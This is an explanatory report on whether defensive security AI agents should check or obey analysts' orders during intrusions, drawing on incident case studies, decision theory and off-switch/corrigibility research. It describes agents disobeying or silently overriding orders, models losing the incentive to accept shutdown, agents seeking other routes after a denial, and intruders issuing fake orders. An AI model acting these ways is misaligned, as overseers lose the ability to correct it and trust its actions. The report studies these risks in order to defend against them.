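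An automatic safety rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites translate its web names into numerical addresses, and a site that cannot reach the data centres stops announcing itself to the rest of the Internet. This makes sense when one site has a fault, because the others can still translate the names. This time every site lost contact at once and withdrew, so nobody could find Facebook's servers, even though the servers that translate the names were still running. Defensive agents that all follow the same rule could fail in the same way. If each one isolates its machine whenever it loses contact with headquarters, a single broken cable could shut down a whole office.

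The engineers could not undo the command remotely, because it had cut off both their normal connection and their backup one. Many of their internal tools had also stopped working. They had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed their work. Isolating a machine is reversible only if somebody can still reach it to reconnect it. An agent should therefore check that it will have a way to reach the machine before it treats isolation as a reversible interim action.

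### A response to an infection that had barely spread

In a case at the US Department of Commerce, people responded to a real security alert with wrong information. In December 2011, the Department of Homeland Security warned Commerce of a possible malware infection. Commerce traced it to systems used by two of its agencies, including the Economic Development Administration (EDA). According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, the first notice to the EDA listed 146 systems, when the correct number was two. A second notice was supposed to correct this, but it was vague and did not say the first was wrong.

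On 24 January 2012, the EDA asked Commerce to isolate its systems from the building's network. EDA staff lost their email and access to websites, and its regional offices lost access to their databases. The Department of Commerce OIG's *Malware Infections on EDA’s Systems Were Overstated and the Disruption of IT* (2013) found no evidence of a widespread infection and nothing to justify the isolation. It also found that Commerce's incident handler lacked the necessary experience and that Commerce's response team had not followed its own procedures.

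The mistake went uncorrected because several organisations seemed to confirm it. According to Techdirt's *Your Tax Dollars At Work*, Commerce's response team came to believe that the EDA had its own evidence of a wider infection. Homeland Security then received a document stating that malware had infected more than half of the EDA's devices, and accepted this without checking. The National Security Agency wrote a worried report based largely on Homeland Security's draft.

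An agent that updates its beliefs from such reports could make the same mistake. Suppose one report of infection raises the probability that a server is compromised from 0.3 to 0.6, as the large file transfer did in the earlier example. If the agent treats three such reports as independent, it will raise the probability to 0.95. But if the second and third reports only repeat the first, they add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.6.

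The EDA then destroyed more than $170,000 worth of equipment, including printers, cameras, keyboards and computer mice, according to the auditors' finding quoted in Securosis' *How Not to Handle a Malware Outbreak*. It stopped in August 2012 only because it had run out of money, and it intended to destroy the remaining equipment, worth over $3 million, once it had more funds. CIO reports that the EDA's chief information officer had continued even after an outside contractor found only minor infections that were easy to remove. CNNMoney (2013) reports that the contractor's investigation alone cost $823,000, and that the other affected agency had removed its malware within weeks. Techdirt puts the EDA's total spending at $2.7 million.

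The order to isolate the systems rested on outdated information, because the EDA was still acting on a list that Commerce had tried to correct. Speed does not explain the error, since the seven weeks between the first warning and the request for isolation left plenty of time to ask which machines had malware and who had examined them. But the vague correction gave the people involved little reason to think there was anything to ask about.

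### How often do responders make mistakes?

The five authorities, Amazon, Facebook and the Commerce auditors describe mistakes without giving a rate for them. The authorities write that administrators are "often" tempted to act too early, and Roebuck says that CISA has seen organisations struggle, but neither says what share of orders are wrong. A later test at Commerce doesn't give a rate either, since it was a single exercise in one office. MeriTalk reports that the department's Inspector General simulated an attack on the Office of the Secretary, whose security team had not set up its tools to detect it and then struggled to respond.

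Famous failures can't show how often operators give mistaken orders, because nobody publishes the orders that went well. Ten mistaken orders amount to an error rate of 20 per cent if a company's analysts gave 50 orders, but 0.2 per cent if they gave 5,000. It can also be hard to tell which orders were mistaken. An analyst may isolate the wrong server and find an intruder there by luck, or make a reasonable choice on the available evidence and turn out to be wrong.

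Showing that pressure causes the errors is harder still. Researchers would have to compare similar analysts handling the same incident with more and less time. A simulated attack would allow this if the organisers recorded every order, along with what the intruder was doing and what the analyst knew at that moment. Researchers could then tell which orders were wrong from the start and which became wrong while the analyst was typing.

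## When is it better to check an instruction than to obey it at once?

If a defensive agent doesn't know how often its orders are wrong, it has to estimate how likely each one is to be wrong and weigh that against the time that asking would give an intruder. If it never questions an order, it will eventually carry out a mistaken one and isolate the wrong server.

When the analyst tells the agent to isolate the engineering file server, he wants to cut off the intruder, and the order is his judgement of how to do that. It is evidence of what he wants, but like an alert it can be faulty, which is a reason to check it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) cites an early version of this idea, the "Do What I Mean" software that Warren Teitelman described in 1970, which corrected programming errors by interpreting the programmer's intent.

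On the other hand, the operator may know things the agent does not. For example, an engineer may have just phoned the analyst about strange files on the engineering server, and the logs would not show the call. Delay also helps the attacker. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the average breakout time fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. The analyst in the earlier example, who reached the alert after thirty minutes, would be a minute too late to confine the average 2025 intruder to one machine.

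When the analyst knows something the agent does not, the agent has good reason not to replace his order with its own choice. That knowledge need not stop the agent from asking about the order, because he can simply confirm it. The main objection to asking is the delay.

### The ask-or-obey calculation

Suppose for now that the operator's answer to a question is always right. Let *p* be the probability that the order is wrong, *L* the loss if the agent carries out a wrong order, and *D* the cost of waiting for the answer. The agent should ask when

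*p* × *L* > *D*

In a hypothetical case, the analyst orders the agent to isolate the engineering file server. The probability that he has named the wrong server is 0.05. The mistake would do harm valued at 200, because the engineers would lose their work while the intruder carried on elsewhere. The expected harm of obeying at once is therefore 10.

An answer would take two minutes, and each minute of delay adds an expected loss of 6. This could represent a 2 per cent chance per minute that the intruder reaches a system where he can do damage valued at 300. Waiting adds a loss of 12, so the agent should obey. But it could also take an interim action while it waits, such as blocking new connections between both file servers and the rest of the network. If this action adds a loss of 5 and reduces the loss from delay to 1 per minute, the total falls to 7, and asking becomes the choice with the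 lowest expected loss.

| Choice | Cost of delay and interim action | Expected cost of a wrong isolation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey at once | 0 | 0.05 × 200 = 10 | 10 |
| Ask and wait | 2 × 6 = 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Take the interim action, ask and wait | 5 + 2 × 1 = 7 | 0 | 7 |

Whether asking is worthwhile depends heavily on how quickly the analyst replies. He must answer within 100 seconds, or within five minutes if the agent takes the interim action. If he can answer in less than one minute, the agent should skip the interim action, because blocking the connections would do more harm than it prevents.

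The probability *p* that the order is wrong matters just as much. If asking carries a loss of 7, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.035, so an agent that applied the average figure of 0.05 to every order would question every order of this kind. It does better to update that figure using its own evidence. Suppose the logs show the intruder on the accounts server but not on the engineering server, and that such logs are ten times as likely when the order is wrong as when it is right. Then *p* rises to (0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95) = 0.34, and obeying at once has an expected loss of 69. If the logs are instead ten times as likely when the order is right, *p* falls to about 0.005 and the expected loss to about 1. The agent can then carry out most orders without asking and question only those that conflict with its evidence.

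### When the answer may also be wrong

A tired analyst can get the answer wrong as well as the order. If *r* is the probability that the agent still isolates the wrong server after hearing the answer, the agent should ask when

(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *D*

With the interim action, *D* is 7 and *L* is 200, so *r* has to be below 0.015. The question is worth asking only if it removes at least 70 per cent of the errors.

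Suppose the analyst picks the wrong server in one answer out of ten, whatever he said in the order. An agent that always followed the answer would isolate the wrong server 10 per cent of the time, twice as often as if it had never asked, and the expected cost would rise from 10 to 27. His answers are less reliable than his orders, which were right 19 times out of 20. Out of 1,000 orders, 50 are wrong. When asked, he corrects 45 of them, but he also changes 95 of the 950 orders that were right.

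An agent that worked this out would keep to the original order even when the analyst changed his mind, because 95 of the 140 changes are mistakes. The analyst's answer would then have no effect on what the agent does, so the agent should not spend two minutes getting it.

The example assumes that a wrong answer is equally likely whether or not the order was wrong. In practice, an analyst who named the wrong server because he misread an alert will probably confirm his mistake, so simply asking him to confirm is worth even less than the example suggests. Asking is worthwhile when the answer rests on better information than the order did. For instance, a question that shows him the login records may make his answer much more reliable than his order was.

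Decision theorists call the expected benefit of an answer the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the concept to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966 and treats an agent's decision to ask for clarification as a special case of it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the concept into a procedure for language-model agents. For each possible question *q*, the agent calculates

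Net value of *q* = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (expected value of the best action now) − (cost of asking)

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts without asking if no question has a net value above zero. In the file-server case, obeying now is worth −10 and a reliable answer would raise this to 0, so the answer is worth 10. The drawbacks of asking reduce that to a net value of −2 without the interim action and 3 with it.

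The usual alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This ignores the stakes, since an agent that is 95 per cent sure of an order would make the same choice whether the order affected a spare printer or the payroll server. Dong and colleagues tested both approaches with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The value-of-information agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. These tasks are much less demanding than an intrusion, because each question carried a fixed penalty and no opponent made progress while the agent waited.

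### The off-switch game

The best-known formal argument for deferring to a person comes from research on how to keep control of capable machines. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a game between a human and a robot. The robot has an action in mind that is worth *U* to the human. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
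- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is uncertain about *U*, which the human knows. A rational human lets the robot proceed only if the action is good, so waiting yields the benefit of good actions without the harm of bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two options, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

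Suppose a defensive agent is considering whether to isolate a server. It estimates that this is worth 40 with probability 0.8 and −100 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 32 − 20 = 12. If the agent first proposes this to an analyst who always judges correctly, the expected value is 32. The gain of 20 is the expected harm that the analyst prevents.

If the analyst misjudges a proposal with probability *e*, waiting is worth 32(1 − *e*) − 20*e*, or 32 − 52*e*. This is better than acting if *e* is below 0.38, so the agent should defer even to a fairly poor judge. But if the agent is 98 per cent sure that isolating the server is right, acting is worth 37.2 and waiting is worth 39.2 − 41.2*e*, so waiting is better only if *e* is below 0.05. The agent should therefore defer to an analyst who is wrong one time in ten when it is doubtful, but not when it is this confident.

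Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general version. They assumed that the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, Δ, is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, E[π′] is its expected value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the true value of the action. It shrinks when the robot has a strong opinion and expects the human to overrule it. The paper's extreme example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch.

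That version assumes that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which is optimistic for a tired analyst on a night shift. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) criticises such assumptions as typically unrealistic and works out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of human error.

The more serious weakness is that the approach depends on the robot's uncertainty being accurate. An agent that is 98 per cent sure because of a forged log will stop asking when a question would be most useful. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in the robot's model of what people value remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems that would still shut down as long as one small, verified part of the program worked correctly. In a defensive agent, that would mean handling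 the command to stop separately from the calculation that weighs checking against obeying.

### Obeying the order or the inferred wish

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes an action and the human decides whether to allow it. But in intrusion response, the operator usually gives an order and the agent must decide how to respond. Milli and colleagues studied this second arrangement, using a robot that cannot ask questions and either carries out the order or does whatever it thinks the human would prefer.

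The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, which for a defensive agent might include downtime, stolen data and lost evidence. The human knows the weights, but the robot has to infer them from the orders it receives. The human usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and the worse an action is, the less likely the human is to order it. If the analyst has ordered a copy of the machine's memory before each of the last 19 isolations but leaves it out of the twentieth order, the agent can infer that he values the evidence and has probably forgotten to ask for the copy.

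Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model of the human, acting on its average estimate of the weights, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys, and does strictly better unless the human is perfectly rational. The advantage comes entirely from the times when it disobeys. The proof covers repeated decisions that do not affect one another, whereas an analyst's orders during an incident build on each other.

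Checking an instruction can be worse than obeying it if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some relevant features from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still outperformed one that obeyed blindly.

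In an intrusion, the feature missing from the agent's model might be the value of watching the attacker. Suppose the analyst orders the agent to leave a compromised server running for an hour so the analyst can find out which other machines the intruder controls. The agent's model includes only downtime and stolen data, and estimates a loss of 20 from isolating the server and 60 from leaving it running. The agent therefore treats the order as a mistake and isolates the server. If losing sight of the intruder adds a loss of 70, the total loss from isolation is 90, which is 30 more than if the agent had obeyed the sound order.

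Milli and colleagues also suggest how a robot could detect that its model is incomplete. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. After each order, it finds the weights that make that order most probable and checks whether the order would be the best action under those weights. When the model's list of features is complete, orders nearly always pass this check. If they often fail, the human is probably responding to something the model leaves out, and the robot should keep obeying. The paper advises aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring on the side of obedience for now.

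A defensive agent can also ask the analyst about an order, which makes this advice easier to follow. If the agent's model of the analyst is wrong, a question wastes two minutes of his time, but silently overriding the order could ruin his investigation. The theorem therefore supports questioning a strange order more strongly than replacing it.

### When each knows something the other does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. During an intrusion, the agent has read logs the analyst hasn't seen, and the analyst knows about phone calls and business plans that the agent has no record of. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, an agent helping a perfectly rational human may do better by sometimes acting without waiting for the human's decision.

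In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Operating system | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

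If the agent always waits, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which averages (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent runs the program for version 1.0 without asking and waits only with the other one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Acting without asking is worthwhile where the worst outcome is mild, as it might be for a reversible block on new connections during an intrusion.

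The agent's advantage disappears if it can tell the user which program it has. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side can share everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. More limited exchanges can, surprisingly, make it best for the agent to defer less often.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how a question can fail even when the person who hears it is rational. A warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf senses that a bracket is broken. The expected result is −840 with a broken bracket and +430 with a sound one. The floor operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so she values the move at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it even if the robot asked. Asking would lower the payoff without changing her decision, so the robot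 goes ahead and the shelf probably collapses. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the move.

An analyst who receives only the question "Proceed with isolation?" is in the same position as the operator in Tong's model, where the question itself has to work as a signal. But a defensive agent can attach the log entry that prompted the question, although the analyst then needs time to read it.

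### When no answer comes

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines the off-switch result when feedback takes effort and the game lasts more than one round. If every question takes effort, the agent's best policy is sometimes to take an action of uncertain value without asking. Over 100 rounds, an agent told to switch off after proposing a bad action may also do better to stay on, because its next proposal might be good. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the agent's work. An analyst needs the same option to stop one isolation without halting the whole response.

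The operator may also not reply. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes this problem in software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. An early version chose once between deciding alone and handing the decision to the user, and it failed badly. In the later version, an assistant planned a sequence of steps. It could hand over the decision and take it back if no reply came. In the meantime, it could accept a small inconvenience to gain time, for example by telling the others that a meeting would start late. The group used the system for more than six months.

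An interim action gives a defensive agent time to wait for a reply in the same way. Once the agent has blocked the connections, it can't recover the loss of 5 from doing so, and each further minute adds a loss of 1. Carrying out the order still has an expected loss of 10, so the agent should stop waiting when it expects the reply to take more than another ten minutes. Its estimate should take the analyst's silence into account, because an analyst who hasn't replied after five minutes has probably left his desk.

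### Opponents, several operators and several agents

The off-switch game and the model of Milli and colleagues both assume that orders come from someone whose goals the agent shares, but an intruder can break that assumption. Industrial Cyber's *FBI, CISA warn of Scattered Spider hackers targeting commercial facilities* quotes a government advisory on Scattered Spider, a criminal group whose members search a victim's chat and email for signs of discovery and frequently join the calls on which defenders plan their response, sometimes creating new identities to do so. An order to reconnect a server could therefore come from the intruder. If the agent sends its question back to the same chat account, the intruder will confirm the order, and the agent will have delayed without reducing the risk. An intruder who knows when the agent questions orders could also plant conflicting evidence to delay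 sound ones.

Honest operators can also have conflicting goals, and then isolating a machine has no single value *U* for the agent to learn. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied agents that serve several people with different preferences. They point out that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply, and that people may have reason to mislead the agent. A finance manager who needs the accounts server for payroll, and learns that the agent weighs losses, could exaggerate the loss from an outage. The ask-or-obey rule can't settle such a dispute, because it takes the size of the loss as given.

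When several agents share one analyst, the analyst's attention becomes the bottleneck. Suppose five agents each face the file-server case at the same moment, and the analyst takes two minutes over each answer. With interim actions in place, the loss is 7 for the first question, 9 for the second, and so on up to 15 for the fifth. If all five ask, the total is 55, which is worse than the 50 for blind obedience. Although each agent would be right to ask if it were alone, the total loss is lowest, at 46, when two ask and three obey.

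Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, proved that no ranking based on each agent's task separately can always put the questions in the best order. They designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules. The simulations assume that every answer is correct.

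Their agents can also search for the missing information after asking, and withdraw the question if they find it. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company's records show which server the analyst meant, and that each search has a 60 per cent chance of finding the entry if it exists. The first search then has a 30 per cent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17 per cent chance, and if that fails too, the third has an 8 per cent chance. The agent should therefore send its question early and search while it waits, since the first search or two may spare the analyst the interruption.

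## How can an agent check an instruction before acting?

An agent that searches the company's records while it waits for an answer is already doing part of the check. The rest is easiest to explain with an example of a short, drastic and vague order.

In the stolen-password case, the analyst has found the intruder's second login by 2:40 and fears there will be more. He tells the agent to "block the finance subnet and reset everyone's passwords". A subnet is a range of network addresses, often those of one department. In this invented company of 500 staff, the finance subnet contains 40 machines, including the accounts file server, which the intruder has searched, and a payment server that sends the payroll to the bank at 6:00. The second server the intruder reached is on another subnet.

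### From one sentence to a list of actions

The agent first confirms who sent the order. The July 2025 update to *Scattered Spider* (FBI and CISA, 2023), a government advisory on the group of that name, describes callers who pose as employees and persuade help desk staff to reset a password and move the employee's login codes to a device the caller controls. An agent that reset passwords for anyone who asked would make this attack easier. The group has also sent employees repeated login prompts until they pressed "Accept", so pressing that button is weak proof of identity. For an order this large, the agent could require a physical security key and have a colleague phone the analyst on a number already on file.

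Next, the agent translates the order into exact actions and targets. "Block" could mean stopping traffic between finance and the Internet, between finance and the rest of the company, or among the finance machines themselves. Blocking traffic at the edge of the subnet would not stop an intruder on the accounts file server from reaching the payment server, because both are inside the subnet.

"Everyone" is even vaguer. *Step By Step Through Enterprise Password Resets*, a guide from Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, covers staff accounts but also the accounts that services use, local accounts on individual machines, keys stored in configuration files and accounts that connect an organisation to cloud services. If the agent reset only the 500 staff passwords, the intruder would still have the backup account.

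The agent then lists what the order leaves out. The method in *Ask Before You Optimize* (2026), designed for business planning problems, keeps a list of open gaps and ties each question to one of them. After sending a question, it marks the gap as asked rather than resolved, so a vague reply doesn't close it. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) separates missing facts from choices that only the user can make. The defensive agent can look up which addresses belong to finance and when the payroll goes out, so it should ask the analyst only about the choices.

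Microsoft (2024) distinguishes password resets that users make at their next login from resets that an administrator imposes at once. User-driven resets are less disruptive, but an intruder with a stolen password may log in before the user does, so the company also needs a second login check. Administrator-driven resets take effect faster but may lock people out until they prove their identity another way.

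The order also leaves out timing. Mandiant advises starting with the krbtgt account and resetting it twice, ten hours apart. If the agent did the first reset at 3:00, it could not do the second before 13:00, so nobody can finish this order tonight. Mandiant also warns that service accounts are usually the hardest to assess. If the agent changes the backup account's password without updating every job that uses it, the nightly backups will stop.

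The agent can now compare the actions with company policy, earlier orders and current evidence. Mandiant expects a company's leadership to approve a mass reset, and in this example policy requires approval from the head of IT. At 2:25, the analyst told the agent that payroll must go out on time, which conflicts with blocking the payment server. The logs show that the intruder has already left the finance subnet, so the block alone will not contain them.

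An action can look harmless on its own and still break an earlier order. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so only the file's history reveals the problem. They built a monitor that records which files went into which others and classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. The "unknown" verdict is useful during an intrusion, because missing logs are not evidence that an order is safe. The monitor detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. For one agent, letting the monitor block actions cut the share of unsafe actions that took effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

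The agent then estimates which services and people the order would affect. Microsoft warns that a mass reset can bring a surge of help desk calls. If 150 of the 500 staff call and each call takes ten minutes, the calls will take 25 hours of work, or more than six hours for a help desk of four. The reset could also lock out the analyst and the agent. Microsoft recommends protecting emergency accounts with strong authentication, such as physical security keys, and monitoring their use. The agent should check that one of these accounts works before it resets anything.

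The agent can test parts of the order without changing anything. It can list the accounts a reset would affect, and apply the proposed firewall rule to yesterday's connection records to see what the rule would have blocked. A company with a digital twin could try the block there first. But yesterday's records will not show a monthly payroll run, so the agent also needs a calendar of such events. A fixed limit, like the one AWS added after its 2017 outage, can cap the damage from anything the tests miss.

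After these checks, the agent treats each part of the order separately:

| Part of the order | Decision | Reason to record |
|---|---|---|
| Block new connections into and out of finance until 3:15 | Interim action | The analyst ordered a block, and nobody needs the bank connection before 6:00 |
| Isolate the accounts file server from the other finance machines | Act | The logs show the intruder there, and the outer block does not stop movement inside the subnet |
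| Disable the backup account | Interim action | The intruder is using it, and the next backup is almost a day away |
| Stop the 6:00 payroll run | Ask | The analyst said at 2:25 that payroll must go out |
| Reset the 500 staff passwords | Pass to the head of IT | Company policy requires a second approval |

The agent starts the first three at the same time to avoid warning the intruder early. It also tells the analyst that his order does not cover the second server, where the intruder may still be logged in.

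Official advice also supports a second approver for drastic steps. After a March 2026 attack on the medical technology company Stryker affected its Microsoft systems, CISA (2026) responded by urging organisations to better secure the systems they use to manage their computers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, CISA recommended requiring a second administrator's approval for high-impact changes such as wiping devices. A second approval protects against an intruder with one administrator's password or an honest mistake. It is weaker against a mistake both administrators share, for example because they have read the same wrong report.

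The record should include the analyst's exact words, the agent's translation, the evidence and any answer. A reviewer can then tell whether a mistake came from the order or the translation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers and pointers to the evidence, because complete copies are expensive at scale. Hossain and colleagues also record the commands the agent issues instead of relying on its account of them. If a company kept such records for every order, it could work out how often its operators' orders are wrong.

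### Writing a question worth answering

The payroll conflict leaves one decision for the analyst. The agent could send him this message over a channel the intruder cannot read:

> Should the 6:00 payroll run go ahead? At 2:25 you said it must, but your latest order blocks the payment server. The intruder was on the accounts file server at 2:16. The logs show no login to the payment server. (a) Opening the payment server's connection to the bank at 5:55 would get staff paid on time, but an intruder on that server could use the connection. (b) Keeping it closed would make payroll late. The current block ends at 3:15. If you have not answered by then, the agent will renew it and phone the duty manager.

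In the message, the agent asks for one decision, gives the evidence for it, and explains the options and what happens if nobody answers. The message should link directly to the log entries so that the analyst can check the claims without searching.

*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, used a similar format. The team wrote one question for each smaller decision and gave each question two options, each with a benefit and a downside. Two researchers independently rated the candidate questions by whether the answer could affect the decision, and the team kept the highest-rated ones. A company could apply the same test to its agent's standard questions before an incident.

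The analyst may want something that neither option offers, such as paying staff from another machine. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting people modify a proposed action as well as approve or reject it, and showing them how easily they could undo it. It also advises that the agent pause if nobody responds. Pausing is a sensible default when sending an email but not during an intrusion, so in the payroll example the agent keeps the temporary block in place and brings in another person.

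The agent also has to understand what a refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. If the analyst refuses to let the agent stop payroll, it must not get the same result by disabling the account that runs payroll. It should record both the command and the result he refused.

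### Why people approve without reading

A routine confirmation box would show only "Block finance subnet and reset all passwords? Yes/No". This repeats the analyst's words but does not show that they conflict with his earlier order or leave out the backup account. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents. In 80 of the 105, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, with some reports in both groups.

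Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding assistant approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. The approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

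Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and an analyst who would have to repair the damage might be more careful. Fatigue could explain the fall during long sessions, although testers who saw more than 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some other way. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly describe clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include blocking a subnet.

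Better approval prompts help, but it is uncertain how much. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
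| The exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Command details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence may be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate of 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals had a plausible range from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests. The participants were unpaid volunteers judging an agent's requests, so security analysts asked about their own orders may behave differently.

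The best interface took 17 seconds longer than the short description. In the file-server example, where each minute of delay added 6 to the loss, this would raise the expected loss by less than 2. A wrong isolation would result in a loss of 200.

That calculation of when to ask counted only the delay caused by the current question. If fatigue makes people less careful, every unnecessary question also makes later answers less reliable. The agent should therefore settle small uncertainties from its own records and save its questions for choices like the payroll run.

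### PocketAgents

People sometimes approve requests without reading them, so some designers put fixed program code between the language model and the network. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a system in which the model investigates and requests an action, but ordinary code determines whether the request takes effect.

Each agent in PocketAgents consists of three files. The manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the fields its report must contain and the limits on its searches. The prompt contains instructions for how the model should investigate. The context file contains facts about the network, such as which machines run monitoring software. A company can add an agent that requests an existing kind of action by adding these three files, without changing the shared code. This makes the new agent's permissions easy to review.

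An investigation goes as follows:

1. A sensor raises an alert, and a program called the dispatcher chooses an agent that handles alerts of that kind.
2. The model searches a read-only collection of network records. The manifest limits how many searches it can make and how many records each search returns.
3. The model submits a structured report, which states whether it has confirmed an attack and, if so, which address and port to block.
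4. The dispatcher checks that the report has all the required fields in the right form and that the manifest allows the action.
5. If the report passes, another piece of code carries out the block, and the system records the result.

An agent can also check whether the target appeared in the records the model searched. This would catch an invented address, but Barbieri and colleagues ran the check only after each trial, so it could not have prevented a bad block.

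Researchers tested two agents on a simulated company network under an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. One agent looked for the connection through which an intruder controls infected machines, and the other looked for stolen files leaving the network. The researchers planned 36 trials with six language models, but technical faults kept three models from starting, which left 18 trials.

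In 13 trials, the system accepted a block and contained the attack on the first machine, and no files were stolen. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. In four trials, the model failed to submit a valid final report, and in one it submitted a valid report that did not confirm an attack. In all five, the attack ran to completion, infecting seven machines and stealing four files. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two.

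One successful trial shows why a precise target matters. A server was sending monitoring data on port 9200 and the intruder's traffic on port 8888 to the same outside address. The agent requested a block on port 8888 only, which stopped the attack without interrupting the monitoring. Blocking the whole address would have stopped both.

The four invalid reports show a weakness of strict checking. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight well-formed reports before its final answer but left the report out of the answer itself, so the system did nothing. Rejecting a malformed request protects the network from the agent but does nothing to stop the intruder. A working system would need to ask the model again or alert an analyst at once.

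Every accepted block applied to the address and port the attacker was using. But all 18 trials included an attack, so they do not show how often the agents would block harmless traffic. Barbieri and colleagues also did not run the same models without the checks. The results show that the system can act and record why it failed, but not that the checks improve the model's decisions.

PocketAgents checks the model's reports, and no operator gives orders in the trials. If an agent translated an analyst's order into such a report, the fixed code could reject an action outside the manifest or a report with no target, but it would miss most of operators' mistakes. "Take the file server off the network" is ambiguous because there are two file servers, but the model could pick one and submit a valid report. Even the extra check would accept the engineering file server as a target, because it is a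 real machine that appears in the logs. An order to wipe a server has the same form whether or not someone has copied its memory. The report also would not show that the analyst had forgotten the backup account.

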